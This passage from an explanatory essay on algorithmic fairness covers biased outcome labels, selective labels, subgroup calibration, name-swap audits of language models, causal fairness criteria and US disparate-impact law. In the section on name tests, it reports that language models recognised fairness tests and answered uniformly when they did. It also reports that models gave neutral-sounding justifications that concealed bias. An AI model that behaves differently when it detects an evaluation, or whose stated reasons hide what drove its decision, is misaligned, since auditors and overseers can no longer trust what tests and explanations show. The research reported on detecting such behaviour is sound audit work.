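The scores were close to calibrated for both races as predictions of cost. But at the score that qualified patients automatically, black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. Severity was assessed from laboratory results and other measurements, which matter because a count of conditions depends partly on whether a doctor has diagnosed them.

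The reason was that black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Accurate predictions of cost therefore underestimated black patients' needs. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distance, mistrust and doctors' treatment of black patients may all reduce the care these patients receive.

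Enforcing independence would have made the selection less fair by reducing black patients' share of it. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically but only 11.9% of the sample, so the tool selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. To estimate a fair share, Obermeyer and colleagues repeatedly replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. Black patients then made up 46.5% of those selected.

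Changing the criterion while keeping cost as the outcome would not have solved the problem, because two hospitals could have the same table of race, score and cost even if black patients were much sicker than white patients at one and equally healthy at the other. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by keeping calibration as the criterion and changing the outcome from cost to illness.

They then trained new models to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. The 3% of patients it ranked as highest-risk accounted for 12.1% of total costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. That difference matters little if the programme exists to help sick people.

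This kind of correction requires someone to have recorded a better outcome. Barocas and colleagues conclude that it may be right to stop using the predictions if people can't agree on an adequate outcome to train on.

### When the outcome is missing

Decision-makers often learn the outcome only for people they select, a problem known as selective labels. The lender in the first table knows that 16 of its 32 borrowers in group b repaid, but not how many of the 68 people it refused would have repaid. The table is based on the assumption that 4 would have. Suppose the true number were 40.

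| Refused people in group b who would have repaid | Approval rate | Positive predictive value | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 68 | 32% | 50% | 16/20 = 80% | 16/80 = 20% |
| 40 of 68 | 32% | 50% | 16/56 = 29% | 16/44 = 36% |

The lender's own records are the same in both cases. The lender can test independence and predictive parity, but neither test would show that it was refusing most of the good borrowers in group b. Separation and the half of sufficiency that covers refused applicants would both show this, but the lender can't calculate either.

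Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, recommends collecting some of the missing outcomes. In HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, she suggests that employers occasionally advance a small random sample of the applicants their tool would reject and track how they perform. If the lender made loans to 17 of the 68 refused applicants, chosen at random, it would expect one of them to repay in the first case and ten in the second. Picking the most promising applicants instead would exaggerate how many good borrowers it was missing.

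The pymetrics models also show how missing outcomes can affect training. For each client, the company trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. Those people hadn't failed at the job, and some might have been good at it. A model trained this way learns to pick out people who resemble current staff, so measuring its error rates against the same labels would not show whether it finds the best applicants.

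### A fairness fix that only looked successful

*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) shows how biased outcomes can make a popular fix appear to work. It uses data from an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in American cities. The researchers designed the résumés so that applicants of different ages were equally qualified. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30, but only 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

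Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate the employers and had each model call back the top 16% of applicants. They then tried a common way of making training data fairer, deleting older applicants without callbacks until both age groups had the same callback rate. They measured fairness as younger applicants' false positive rate minus older applicants' rate, so a positive number means bias against older people.

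| Training data for the random forest | Callbacks used for testing | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.038 |
| Equalised by deletion | Original | −0.031 |
| Equalised by deletion | Repaired | 0.042 |
| Repaired | Repaired | 0.017 |

The employers' actual decisions were biased. Some younger applicants counted as suitable only because employers preferred them, and some older applicants counted as unsuitable only because of their age. So when the fix was tested against those decisions, it seemed to have overcorrected in favour of older applicants.

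Sariola and colleagues estimated how much each applicant's age affected their chance of a callback, then changed the labels until both groups had the same callback rate. With the repaired labels, the same training method showed a bias against older applicants (0.042 for the random forest and 0.095 for a neural network). When they removed more of the older applicants with callbacks from the data, roughly doubling the employers' bias, the random forest's gap was −0.038 on the biased labels and 0.133 on the repaired ones.

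The change of sign is good evidence that biased labels can reverse a verdict, but the size of the gap is less certain. Nobody knows which employers would have decided differently without age bias, and Sariola and colleagues accept that the repair may introduce biases of its own. Their procedure, as published, also changes the labels of older applicants for whom age seems to have mattered least, although their stated aim is to change the decisions that age affected most. The models also predicted poorly, with AUCs below 0.6.

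Independence would not have settled the matter. Repairing the test labels doesn't change whom a model calls back, so it leaves the callback rate of each age group unchanged. Those rates can show whether a model calls back fewer older people, but not whether it picks the right people in each group. Sariola and colleagues knew how many labels to change because the experiment guaranteed that both groups were equally qualified, but an employer with real applicants has no such guarantee.

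## What must a test know to see more?

A table of counts can't distinguish profiling from scoring by wealth, or show that a lender favours one half of a group over the other. To detect such things, an auditor needs something more, such as people's features, the chance to query the predictor, a measure of how alike two people are, the predictor's rule or a causal model. Hardt and colleagues designed their test to avoid judgements about what features mean, but most of these additions reintroduce them.

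### Comparing people with the same features

Conditional parity requires equal approval rates among people who share a set of features, W, that the auditor considers legitimate grounds for the decision:

Ŷ ⊥ A, given W.

If W is empty, this is just independence. If W is the department, it is the comparison that Bickel and colleagues made at Berkeley.

Suppose group b in the first table of counts has 20 high earners and 80 low earners. One lender approves 16 high earners and 16 low earners, and another approves 10 high earners and 22 low earners. Both make 32 loans, and if 16 of each lender's loans go to repayers, the two lenders have the same table. But if both approve 80% of high earners in group a, only the first lender approves high earners at the same rate in both groups, since the second approves 50% of those in group b. A test that conditions on income detects this difference.

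*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a method for auditing rankings without building a separate table for every combination of features. The method predicts both the ranking and the sensitive attribute from the legitimate features, subtracts those predictions, and tests whether the remainders are still associated.

The main danger is that W may include the feature used to discriminate. The redlining bank in the last section approved everyone in the north of the city and nobody in the south, so it passes conditional parity given neighbourhood. If the auditor instead compares applicants with a 90% chance of repaying, the bank approves 86% of the white ones and 29% of the black ones. Adding more features to W makes the test easier to pass. If W contains every input of a blind predictor that uses no randomness, the predictor passes automatically,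 because people with the same inputs always get the same decision.

Defenders of the test can reply that W should contain only features the decision-maker needs for its stated purpose. This rule is sensible, but people can still disagree about which features the purpose requires. An auditor can at least report the gap for several choices of W, so readers can see which feature makes it disappear.

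Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses features to check a score in many overlapping subgroups. The auditor chooses a small tolerance α and a collection of subgroups, such as all those definable by any three features. In every subgroup, among people with score r, the share with Y = 1 must be within α of r. In practice, the auditor must ignore combinations of subgroup and score that contain very few people.

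The redlining bank gave everyone in the south a score of 60%, which was calibrated within each race. Suppose credit histories distinguish the applicants with a 90% chance of repaying from those with a 30% chance. Black applicants in the south with good histories then score 60% but repay 90% of the time, so the score fails multicalibration.

A developer can repair such a score by finding a miscalibrated subgroup, shifting its scores by the size of the error, and repeating. Each shift reduces the mean squared error by the share of people affected times the square of the shift. For example, correcting an error of 0.3 for a tenth of all applicants reduces the mean squared error by 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009. The mean squared error can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

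The search is the difficult part, and it is a learning problem like the search for hidden subgroups. Hu's objection to calibration also applies, because an imperfect score is always miscalibrated for some group. Multicalibration offers a guarantee only for the subgroups in a given collection, so the auditor has to choose a collection that is broad enough to matter and simple enough to check.

Testing calibration in subgroups also can't detect an objectionable use of accurate information. The Bayes optimal score is calibrated in every subgroup that its features define, so the lender in the profiling scenario would pass every such test once it expressed its scores as probabilities.

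### Changing one entry

An auditor with query access can submit the same application twice, changing only a signal of group membership, and compare the decisions. If the predictor is deterministic and the decisions differ, the signal caused the difference. This test needs no outcome data, so it works even when nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have succeeded.

The method comes from labour economics. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that employers in Boston and Chicago called back fictitious applicants with distinctively white names 50% more often than those with distinctively black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the design to 14 language models. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they wrote four pairs of candidate profiles, with the two profiles in each pair identical except for the name. Each model had to answer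 yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, returned yes for only the white name in 953 pairs and for only the black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, though only one model represents the older generation.

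The average gap can also understate how much names matter. The model with the largest gap, Llama-3.1-8B, gave different answers in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or 15%, but many of these differences cancelled out, leaving the gap of 3 points. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined nearly a million résumé summaries written by language models and similarly found that the name affected how a model described identical qualifications, without consistently favoring any group. An auditor can also swap two names associated with the same race to find out whether such differences come from race or from any change of name.

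Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They combined 12 applications in each field with 40 names and asked the models to rate applications, accept or reject them, and rank them in sets of four. None of the 36 comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models rated applications with black names 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale than those with white names.

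Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether their method could find a bias. When they planted a disparity of 0.5 standard deviations in the triage rankings, they recovered 0.48. They couldn't reliably detect planted disparities of 0.1 or less, so they may have missed small biases. After collecting more hiring rankings, they could rule out a penalty for black names larger than about a twentieth of a place.

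A harder problem is that the models could tell when they were being tested. Given four identical applications under different names, they ranked all four equally every time. When asked what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the equal rankings are not evidence about race. To hide the purpose, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed the names across applications of different quality. The models then mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time. The ranking results come from these mixed sets.

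One of their own checks shows how easily such a test can go wrong. When they reworded the instructions, the models seemed to rate black names 0.32 points lower, but the schedule happened to pair black names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the new wording had almost no effect.

The result can also depend on the setting and on how the auditor signals race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave eight earlier models real mortgage applications with randomly assigned races and credit scores. When the application stated the borrower's race, black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher than white applicants' to be approved at the same rate. Telling the main model to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage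 points.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions of this kind can fail. They added details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Models that had shown little bias in a simpler test then had gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, favouring black and female candidates. An auditor should therefore test a predictor with the instructions and documents it will receive in use.

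Critics of name tests object that a name is a weak signal of race and may also suggest social class. A real applicant's dialect, address and education may reveal more. The test is still good evidence about the signal it changes, particularly when it finds an effect, but passing it proves much less. The redlining bank would pass because it doesn't use names. Swapping the address as well would show that neighbourhood affects the decision, but not whether it should.

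### Deciding who is similar

The 2012 proposal by Dwork and colleagues to treat similar people similarly is known as individual fairness. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, give the usual formal version. If f(x) is the chance of approval for someone with features x, and d(x, x′) is the distance between two people, then every pair must satisfy

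|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′).

The chances of approval for two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may therefore differ by at most 10 percentage points. The last section described a lender that approved all the repayers in one half of a group and 60% of those in the other half. If the measure places some pairs of these repayers close together, the test can detect the difference without anyone defining the halves as groups.

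The requirement can rule out even a simple score cutoff. If a lender approves everyone with a score of 700 or more, someone with 700 is certain to be approved and someone with 699 has no chance. This violates the condition unless the measure puts those two people at the greatest possible distance. To comply, the lender would need a lottery in which the chance of approval rises gradually with the score, like the one Small and colleagues proposed.

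It can be too weak in other respects. A lender that gives everyone a 50% chance of approval passes under any measure, although it ignores every difference between applicants. If the measure puts two groups far apart, the lender can also treat them very differently. Dwork and colleagues related the largest possible gap in approval rates to the average distance an analyst would have to move applicants in group b to reproduce group a's mix of features. If that distance is 0.15, approval rates can differ by up to 15 percentage points.

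The test's result therefore depends on how distance is measured, and no measure is neutral. Straight-line distance depends on the units. With income in dollars and employment in years, a ten-year difference in employment counts for less than an $11 difference in income. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use this kind of distance for simplicity and say that a faithful measure would need deep knowledge of the field.

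Choosing sensible units doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an admissions test underestimates students in group b by 50 points. A fair measure should treat a student from group b with 600 points as equal to a student from group a with 650. But anyone who knew to make that adjustment would already have answered the main question, whether the test was fair.

Dwork and colleagues replied that a decision-maker already relies on some idea of similarity, and that publishing the measure lets others criticise and improve it. They suggested that a regulator or civil rights organisation might propose the measure. This is a good argument for openness, but it doesn't provide a way to settle disagreements about the measure.

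As a practical compromise, Pérez-Peralta and colleagues calculate the ratio of the difference in treatment to the distance for every pair, and check the 99th percentile, which is more stable than the maximum. With 1,000 applicants there are 499,500 pairs, so this ignores the 4,995 with the highest ratios. Another compromise, consistency, compares each person's prediction with the average for their nearest neighbours. A lender that refused everyone on one street could score well on it, because those applicants' nearest neighbours in the data might be refused too.

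### Reading the rule

If the auditor has the list of inputs, people can judge which ones are acceptable. The simplest standard, which *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls anti-classification, is that the predictor must not use the sensitive attribute. Stricter versions also exclude features that closely track it.

A review of a model's rules can detect things that no list of past decisions shows. In the last section, two credit models made identical predictions on every recorded case, but only one used gender. A reviewer who could read the rules would see that difference, and would also see that the redlining bank used only zip codes.

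The reviewer needs access that companies may refuse, and reasons for accepting some features and rejecting others. Even a careful review may not remove information about group membership, because other features can also encode it. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added a line about membership of a college's alumni network. They used two historically black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two mostly white ones of similar standing in the same cities, Georgetown and Emory. This line alone biased the models' decisions. The bias shrank when they neutralised the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using unrelated text. This suggests that the models treated the college at least partly as a signal of race, though it might signal other things too.

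The models gave neutral-sounding justifications for their decisions, so their written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Removing explicit clues doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which dialect alone changed models' decisions and nine models could infer demographic identity from the prose of anonymised résumés. A language model's "list of inputs" is a whole document, so a reviewer can't approve it feature by feature.

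Removing a feature can also hurt the people its removal was meant to protect, as when COMPAS overestimated women's risk by ignoring gender. To avoid this, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, according to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*.

Ferrara describes a way to examine how a model uses its features. For each prediction, standard software estimates how much each feature raised or lowered the score. A second model then predicts each person's group from these contributions. Suppose income adds 10 points on average for group a and subtracts 10 for group b, while years in the current job do the reverse. The groups' average scores are equal, but the second model can easily distinguish the groups, and Ferrara counts this as unequal treatment.

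This can reveal biases that cancel out in the totals. The standard is also very demanding, because a model will tend to fail whenever it relies on a feature that differs between groups, even a relevant one. The result is most useful for showing a reviewer which features to examine.

An auditor who can inspect a language model's internals can detect more. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma-3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. They found no racial gap in its decisions, but its internal representations of the two versions moved further apart through most of its layers. By amplifying this difference and adding it back in the middle layers, they could reverse nearly all of the decisions they targeted, though the effect was much stronger in one direction than in the other.

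This shows that a model can pass a name test while containing information about race that can change its decisions. It doesn't show that the information changed any decision in normal use, because Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied the average difference by as much as 40. They also found that prompts and light retraining could produce biased decisions, which is a better reason to worry about how the model might behave later.

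### Intervening on a proxy

A causal model can answer questions about what would happen if something changed. Kilbertus and colleagues use one to define proxy discrimination. A proxy, P, is something that group membership influences and that should not affect the prediction, such as a name. A score R is free of proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)).

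The notation do(P = p) means that someone sets the proxy to p and lets the variables it affects change in response. This differs from selecting people whose proxy already equals p, because those people may also differ from everyone else in other ways.

Their worked example has a sensitive attribute A, a proxy P and a feature X:

P = α_P·A + N_P

X = α_X·A + β·P + N_X

R = λ_P·P + λ_X·X.

N_P and N_X stand for all other influences on P and X, and are independent of A and of each other. The numbers α_P, α_X and β describe the world, while the developer chooses λ_P and λ_X.

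To intervene, replace the first equation with P = p. Then substitute the second equation into the third:

R = (λ_P + λ_X·β)·p + λ_X·(α_X·A + N_X).

The score must not depend on p, so the first bracket has to be zero. This gives λ_P = −λ_X·β and therefore

R = λ_X·(X − β·P).

The developer can now choose λ_X to predict as well as possible.

Suppose A is 1 for group b and 0 for group a, P measures how strongly a name suggests group b, and X is income in thousands of dollars. Let α_P = 4, α_X = −5 and β = −2, and add a constant of 60 to X. Each extra point on the name scale lowers a person's income by $2,000, perhaps because past employers discriminated. With λ_X = 1, the score is X + 2P.

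A lender that ignored names would use X alone, and the effect of names on income would still affect its scores. To remove that effect, the lender must use the name and add the $2,000 back. Ignoring the proxy is enough only if the proxy doesn't influence any of the features. The corrected score is still 5 points lower on average for group b, because the definition allows group membership to affect income in ways other than through the name.

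The developer also has to estimate β correctly. If the groups are equal in size and N_P has variance 1, a straight line fitted to income and names has a slope of −3, not −2, because group membership affects both. A developer who used this slope would choose X + 3P, which rewards people for having names that suggest group b. Including A in the regression would give the right value here, but only because the causal model is correct.

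### Rival graphs

The same data could have come from a different world. Suppose names have no effect on income, and N_P is an unrecorded part of family background that affects both:

P = 4A + N_P

X = 60 − 13A − 2N_P + N_X.

Substituting P into the original equation for X gives this formula, so A, P and X have the same joint distribution in both worlds. But changing a name in the second world leaves income unchanged. There, X alone is free of proxy discrimination and X + 2P is not, the reverse of the first world. The developer can't determine which score to use by collecting more data on the same three variables.

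If past employers agreed, researchers might be able to check whether names affected hiring or pay by sending them matched résumés. Without such evidence, the verdict depends on an assumption about the past. Kilbertus and colleagues accept this limit but argue that a causal approach is still useful because it requires people to state and defend their assumptions.

### What if you had belonged to another group?

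Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, asks whether a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, write it as

E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X],

where D is the decision, D(a′) is the decision after changing the person's group to a′, and X here includes the person's actual group. The change affects everything that group membership influences, so it goes further than swapping a name on a form.

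If someone from group a in the first world has a name score of 3 and an income of 56, the equations give N_P = 3 and N_X = 2. If we keep those two values and change the group to b, the name score rises to 4 + 3 = 7 and income falls to 60 − 5 − 14 + 2 = 43.

| Score | As a member of group a | As a member of group b |
|---|---|---|
| X | 56 | 43 |
| X + 2P | 62 | 57 |
| X + 2P + 5A | 62 | 62 |
| X + 3.25P | 65.75 | 65.75 |

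Only the third and fourth scores are counterfactually fair. The third uses group membership directly. The fourth doesn't, but it fails the test for proxy discrimination because it rises by 1.25 for each point on the name scale. So even people who agree on the causal model can reach different conclusions if they use different causal criteria.

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of group membership, including effects that many people would accept, whereas path-specific fairness rules out only effects that act through certain causal paths. Nilforoshan and colleagues give the example of a college that accepts race's effect on test scores through school preparation but not through access to coaching. Suppose better opportunities would have raised a student's score by 60 points through preparation and 30 through coaching. The college then compares its decision with the one it would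 have made if the score were 30 points higher, not 90, so it has to know how many of the 90 points come from each path.

### Does it reduce to independence?

The third score in the table equals 60 + N_X, which has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies independence. Any counterfactually fair score does too, if nothing in the model influences group membership and the data are not a selected sample. Under those conditions, the distribution of scores in each group is the one we would see if everyone belonged to that group, and for a counterfactually fair score this distribution is the same for both groups.

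Lucas Rosenblatt and Teal Witter went further in a 2023 conference paper, arguing that counterfactual fairness is "basically" demographic parity. They claimed that developers can also modify any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity to make it counterfactually fair. In their tests, simple methods did better than more elaborate causal ones on fairness and accuracy. They recommended preserving the order of individuals within each group as a more transparent goal.

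Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the original proposal, rejected the equivalence in 2024. A simple case supports him. Suppose N_X is distributed symmetrically around zero, and a lender scores group a at 60 + N_X and group b at 60 − N_X. The groups' scores have the same distribution, so independence holds. But someone with N_X = 2 would score 62 in group a and 58 in group b. Within group b, the lender favours the people it would rank lowest if they belonged to group a. The predictor is unfair as it stands, even though a developer could modify it to make it fair.

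The other direction can also fail if the data are a selected sample. If only people with incomes above 50 apply for loans, applicants from group b will tend to have higher N_X, because they need a higher N_X to reach that income. The score 60 + N_X will then be higher on average for group b among applicants, although it is counterfactually fair.

When Rosenblatt and Witter's assumptions hold, an auditor can therefore prove that a predictor is not counterfactually fair by finding a gap in approval rates, but equal rates don't prove that it is fair in this sense. The auditor needs only A and Ŷ to check for a gap.

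### Can anyone change a person's race or sex?

Some critics doubt that these counterfactuals make sense. A common principle in statistics is "no causation without manipulation", and nobody can assign a person a different race at birth. It is also unclear whether a black applicant, had she been white, would have the same parents, neighbourhood and school.

In 2020, Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a deeper objection to causal graphs in which sex is a variable that influences others, such as department choice. They argued that features like department choice partly make up sex as a social category and are not separate effects of it. If so, an arrow from sex to department choice misdescribes the relationship, and it may be impossible to change sex while holding the rest of the social world fixed.

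Nilforoshan and colleagues note that one response is to study perceived race. The manipulation is then clear, because a researcher can change the name on an application or hide a person's appearance. Kilbertus and colleagues separate proxies from the sensitive attribute for a similar reason. Changing a signal works well for studying how a decision-maker reacts to it, but it can't answer the larger question of how race affected the person's schools and past jobs, because swapping the name on a résumé leaves those unchanged.

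### Policies that everyone could improve on

Even an agreed causal model may lead to a poor policy. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a college that can admit only some of its applicants. The value of admitting a student is the student's chance of graduating, plus a bonus, λ, if the student belongs to an underrepresented group. People with a stake in the decision may disagree about the size of λ, which can be zero but not negative.

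A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if some other feasible policy is better for every such person. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that causal fairness constraints almost always lead to dominated policies, where "almost always" has the same technical sense as in the earlier theorem about unequal false positive rates. Their result covers path-specific fairness and causal versions of separation, which replace the recorded outcome with the one a person would have had if admitted. The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* extends the argument to several non-causal criteria.

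Counterfactual fairness can require a college to give everyone the same chance of admission. Suppose the college sees only race and a test score, and many different histories could lie behind each score, so a student with a given score could have had any of a range of scores as a member of the other group. Under counterfactual fairness, the students with the highest chance of admission must have the same average chance in the other group. No score carries a higher chance, so every score they might have had there must carry that same chance. The same reasoning then applies to students in the other group with those scores, and to the scores they might have had in the first group. If every score is possible, the college must give everyone the same chance. The linear example avoided this result because its equations gave each person exactly one counterfactual version.

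Suppose 200 people apply to a college with 100 places. Applicants with high scores have a 90% chance of graduating, compared with 40% for those with low scores. Group a has 60 high scorers and 40 low scorers, while group b, which is underrepresented, has 40 high scorers and 60 low scorers. The college could hold a lottery or admit 49 high scorers from group a, along with all 40 high scorers and 11 low scorers from group b.

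| | Lottery | Chosen by score and group |
|---|---|---|
| Students admitted from group b | 50 | 51 |
| Expected graduates | 65 | 84.5 |

The second policy has more graduates and more students from group b, so it is better whatever the value of λ.

This is a strong argument against using such constraints to design an admissions policy, but it depends on which preferences the theorem allows. Someone who objects to giving students with the same score different chances because of their race may prefer the lottery, and the theorem excludes that preference. Like the earlier theorem, it also doesn't establish how large the loss is, so the usual loss may be much smaller than in this example.

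The theorem matters less to an auditor. Finding that race affected a decision through access to coaching could be a good reason to investigate the test or pay for coaching, even if forcing the effect to zero would leave everyone worse off.

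## Does discrimination law ask about results or about reasons?

American law considers both, through two doctrines. Disparate treatment concerns reasons, and an employer breaks the law by treating someone worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact starts from results, so a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful, even if nobody meant to discriminate, if it harms one group more than another and the employer can't justify it. Both doctrines apply to employment under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces.

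An oblivious test can't establish disparate treatment. Two credit models with identical predictions have the same table of counts, even if only one uses gender. Statistics can still support a claim about reasons, because a large gap needs an explanation. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes adverse-impact analysis, the comparison of results across groups, as a statistical method, not a third legal theory.

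A blind predictor can still face a claim of disparate treatment. Lipton and colleagues point out that the doctrine also covers deliberate discrimination through a stand-in for group, such as a literacy test for voters. They call blindness "treatment parity" to keep the technical condition separate from the legal question.

### Griggs and the three steps

Disparate impact entered American law through the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma or passing scores on intelligence tests for jobs at one of its plants. The Court cited census figures showing that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well, and employees without diplomas had continued to perform satisfactorily.

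The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Court ruled against the company. It held that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation".

Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case that reaches trial now has three steps. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets them out, although this Justice Department opinion is otherwise opposed to the doctrine.

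| Step | Who must prove it | What they must show | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker | A particular practice causes unequal results | Group and decision, for that practice |
| 2 | Employer | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | What the job requires, and how the practice relates to it |
| 3 | Worker | The employer refuses an equally effective practice that would cause less disparity | Features to build the alternative from, and outcomes to compare |

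The first step is close to a test of independence, but the worker also has to identify the practice responsible for the disparity. In *Wards Cove* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the other jobs. The Supreme Court said this wasn't enough, because many innocent causes could produce the same imbalance. If an employer screens résumés, sets a test and then interviews, a worker needs a separate table of results by group for each stage.

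The second step doesn't involve group membership. A record of predictions and outcomes can help here, as when the lender's record shows that approved applicants are far more likely to repay than refused ones. But a record can't show that the outcome is the right one to predict. The hospital tool would have looked just as well justified by its record, although it predicted costs and the programme existed to help sick people.

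The third step needs the most information, because someone has to propose a practice that doesn't exist yet and show that it would work.

### The four-fifths rule

For the first step, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If the lender's approvals were job offers, its ratio of 0.64 (32% against 50%) would fall below the four-fifths threshold.

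The ratio doesn't depend on sample size. If an employer hires five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio is 0.6, but the gap could easily be chance. If it hires 50% and 48% from groups of 10,000, the ratio is 0.96, although chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. The guidelines therefore also allow agencies to consider statistical significance. The ratio does depend on whether you count acceptances or rejections. An employer that accepts 98% of one group and 96% of another has an acceptance ratio of 0.98, but it rejects the second group twice as often.

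A practice that fails the rule isn't necessarily illegal, because the employer can still justify it at the second step. Raghavan and Kim (2026) observe that many efforts to make algorithms fair refer to the rule as a measure of compliance with discrimination law. This is a mistake, because the rule applies only to the first step of a case.

The third step requires information that the table lacks. To reach a ratio of 0.8 without better information, the employer could hire eight more people from the 68 it rejected in group b. Only about one in seventeen of them would do well, so it would probably gain seven or eight poor workers. Or it could reject ten of the people it hired from group a, chosen at random, and lose about eight good workers. Neither option is as effective as the current test, so the worker would have to find a better one, and the table contains no features from which to build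 it.

Passing on the overall totals isn't a complete defence either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written exam to decide who was eligible for promotion. Black candidates passed 54% of the time and white candidates 80%, a ratio of 0.68. The agency then promoted 23% of all black candidates and 13.5% of all white candidates. The Supreme Court held that the better overall result didn't excuse the exam, because Title VII protects the individuals the exam had shut out. Pooling the pymetrics results raises a similar problem.

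### New York City's published ratios

New York City has made employers publish this kind of ratio since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median.

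This is almost a pure oblivious test that uses only A and the prediction. It needs no job performance data, so the company that chose carefully in group a and picked names at random in group b would publish a ratio of 1.00. Checking combinations of race and sex catches some of the gaps that comparing each separately would miss. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish 0.64 and keep using the tool.

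In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. They couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace a human decision or carry great weight in one, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city's telephone line also misdirected most of the auditors' test calls about the law. Many job seekers didn't get a published ratio, though such a ratio may be little help in judging a tool's fairness.

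### The federal retreat

Since April 2025, federal policy has been to eliminate the disparate impact doctrine "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". President Trump set this policy in an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which tells agencies to give enforcement of the doctrine low priority and to review pending cases and existing court settlements. The order argues that the doctrine pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits.

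The EEOC announced in September 2025 that it would end its disparate-impact investigations, according to a letter from Representative Bobby Scott. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, saying they exceed its authority (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). In October, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

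The legal argument is in the June 2026 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which concludes that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional. The opinion keeps the three steps but makes each harder for workers:

- Workers must prove that the specific practice, and not some outside factor, caused the gap.
- Employers need only show that the practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements count as job related unless someone proves otherwise.
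- Any alternative must work just as well, including on cost.

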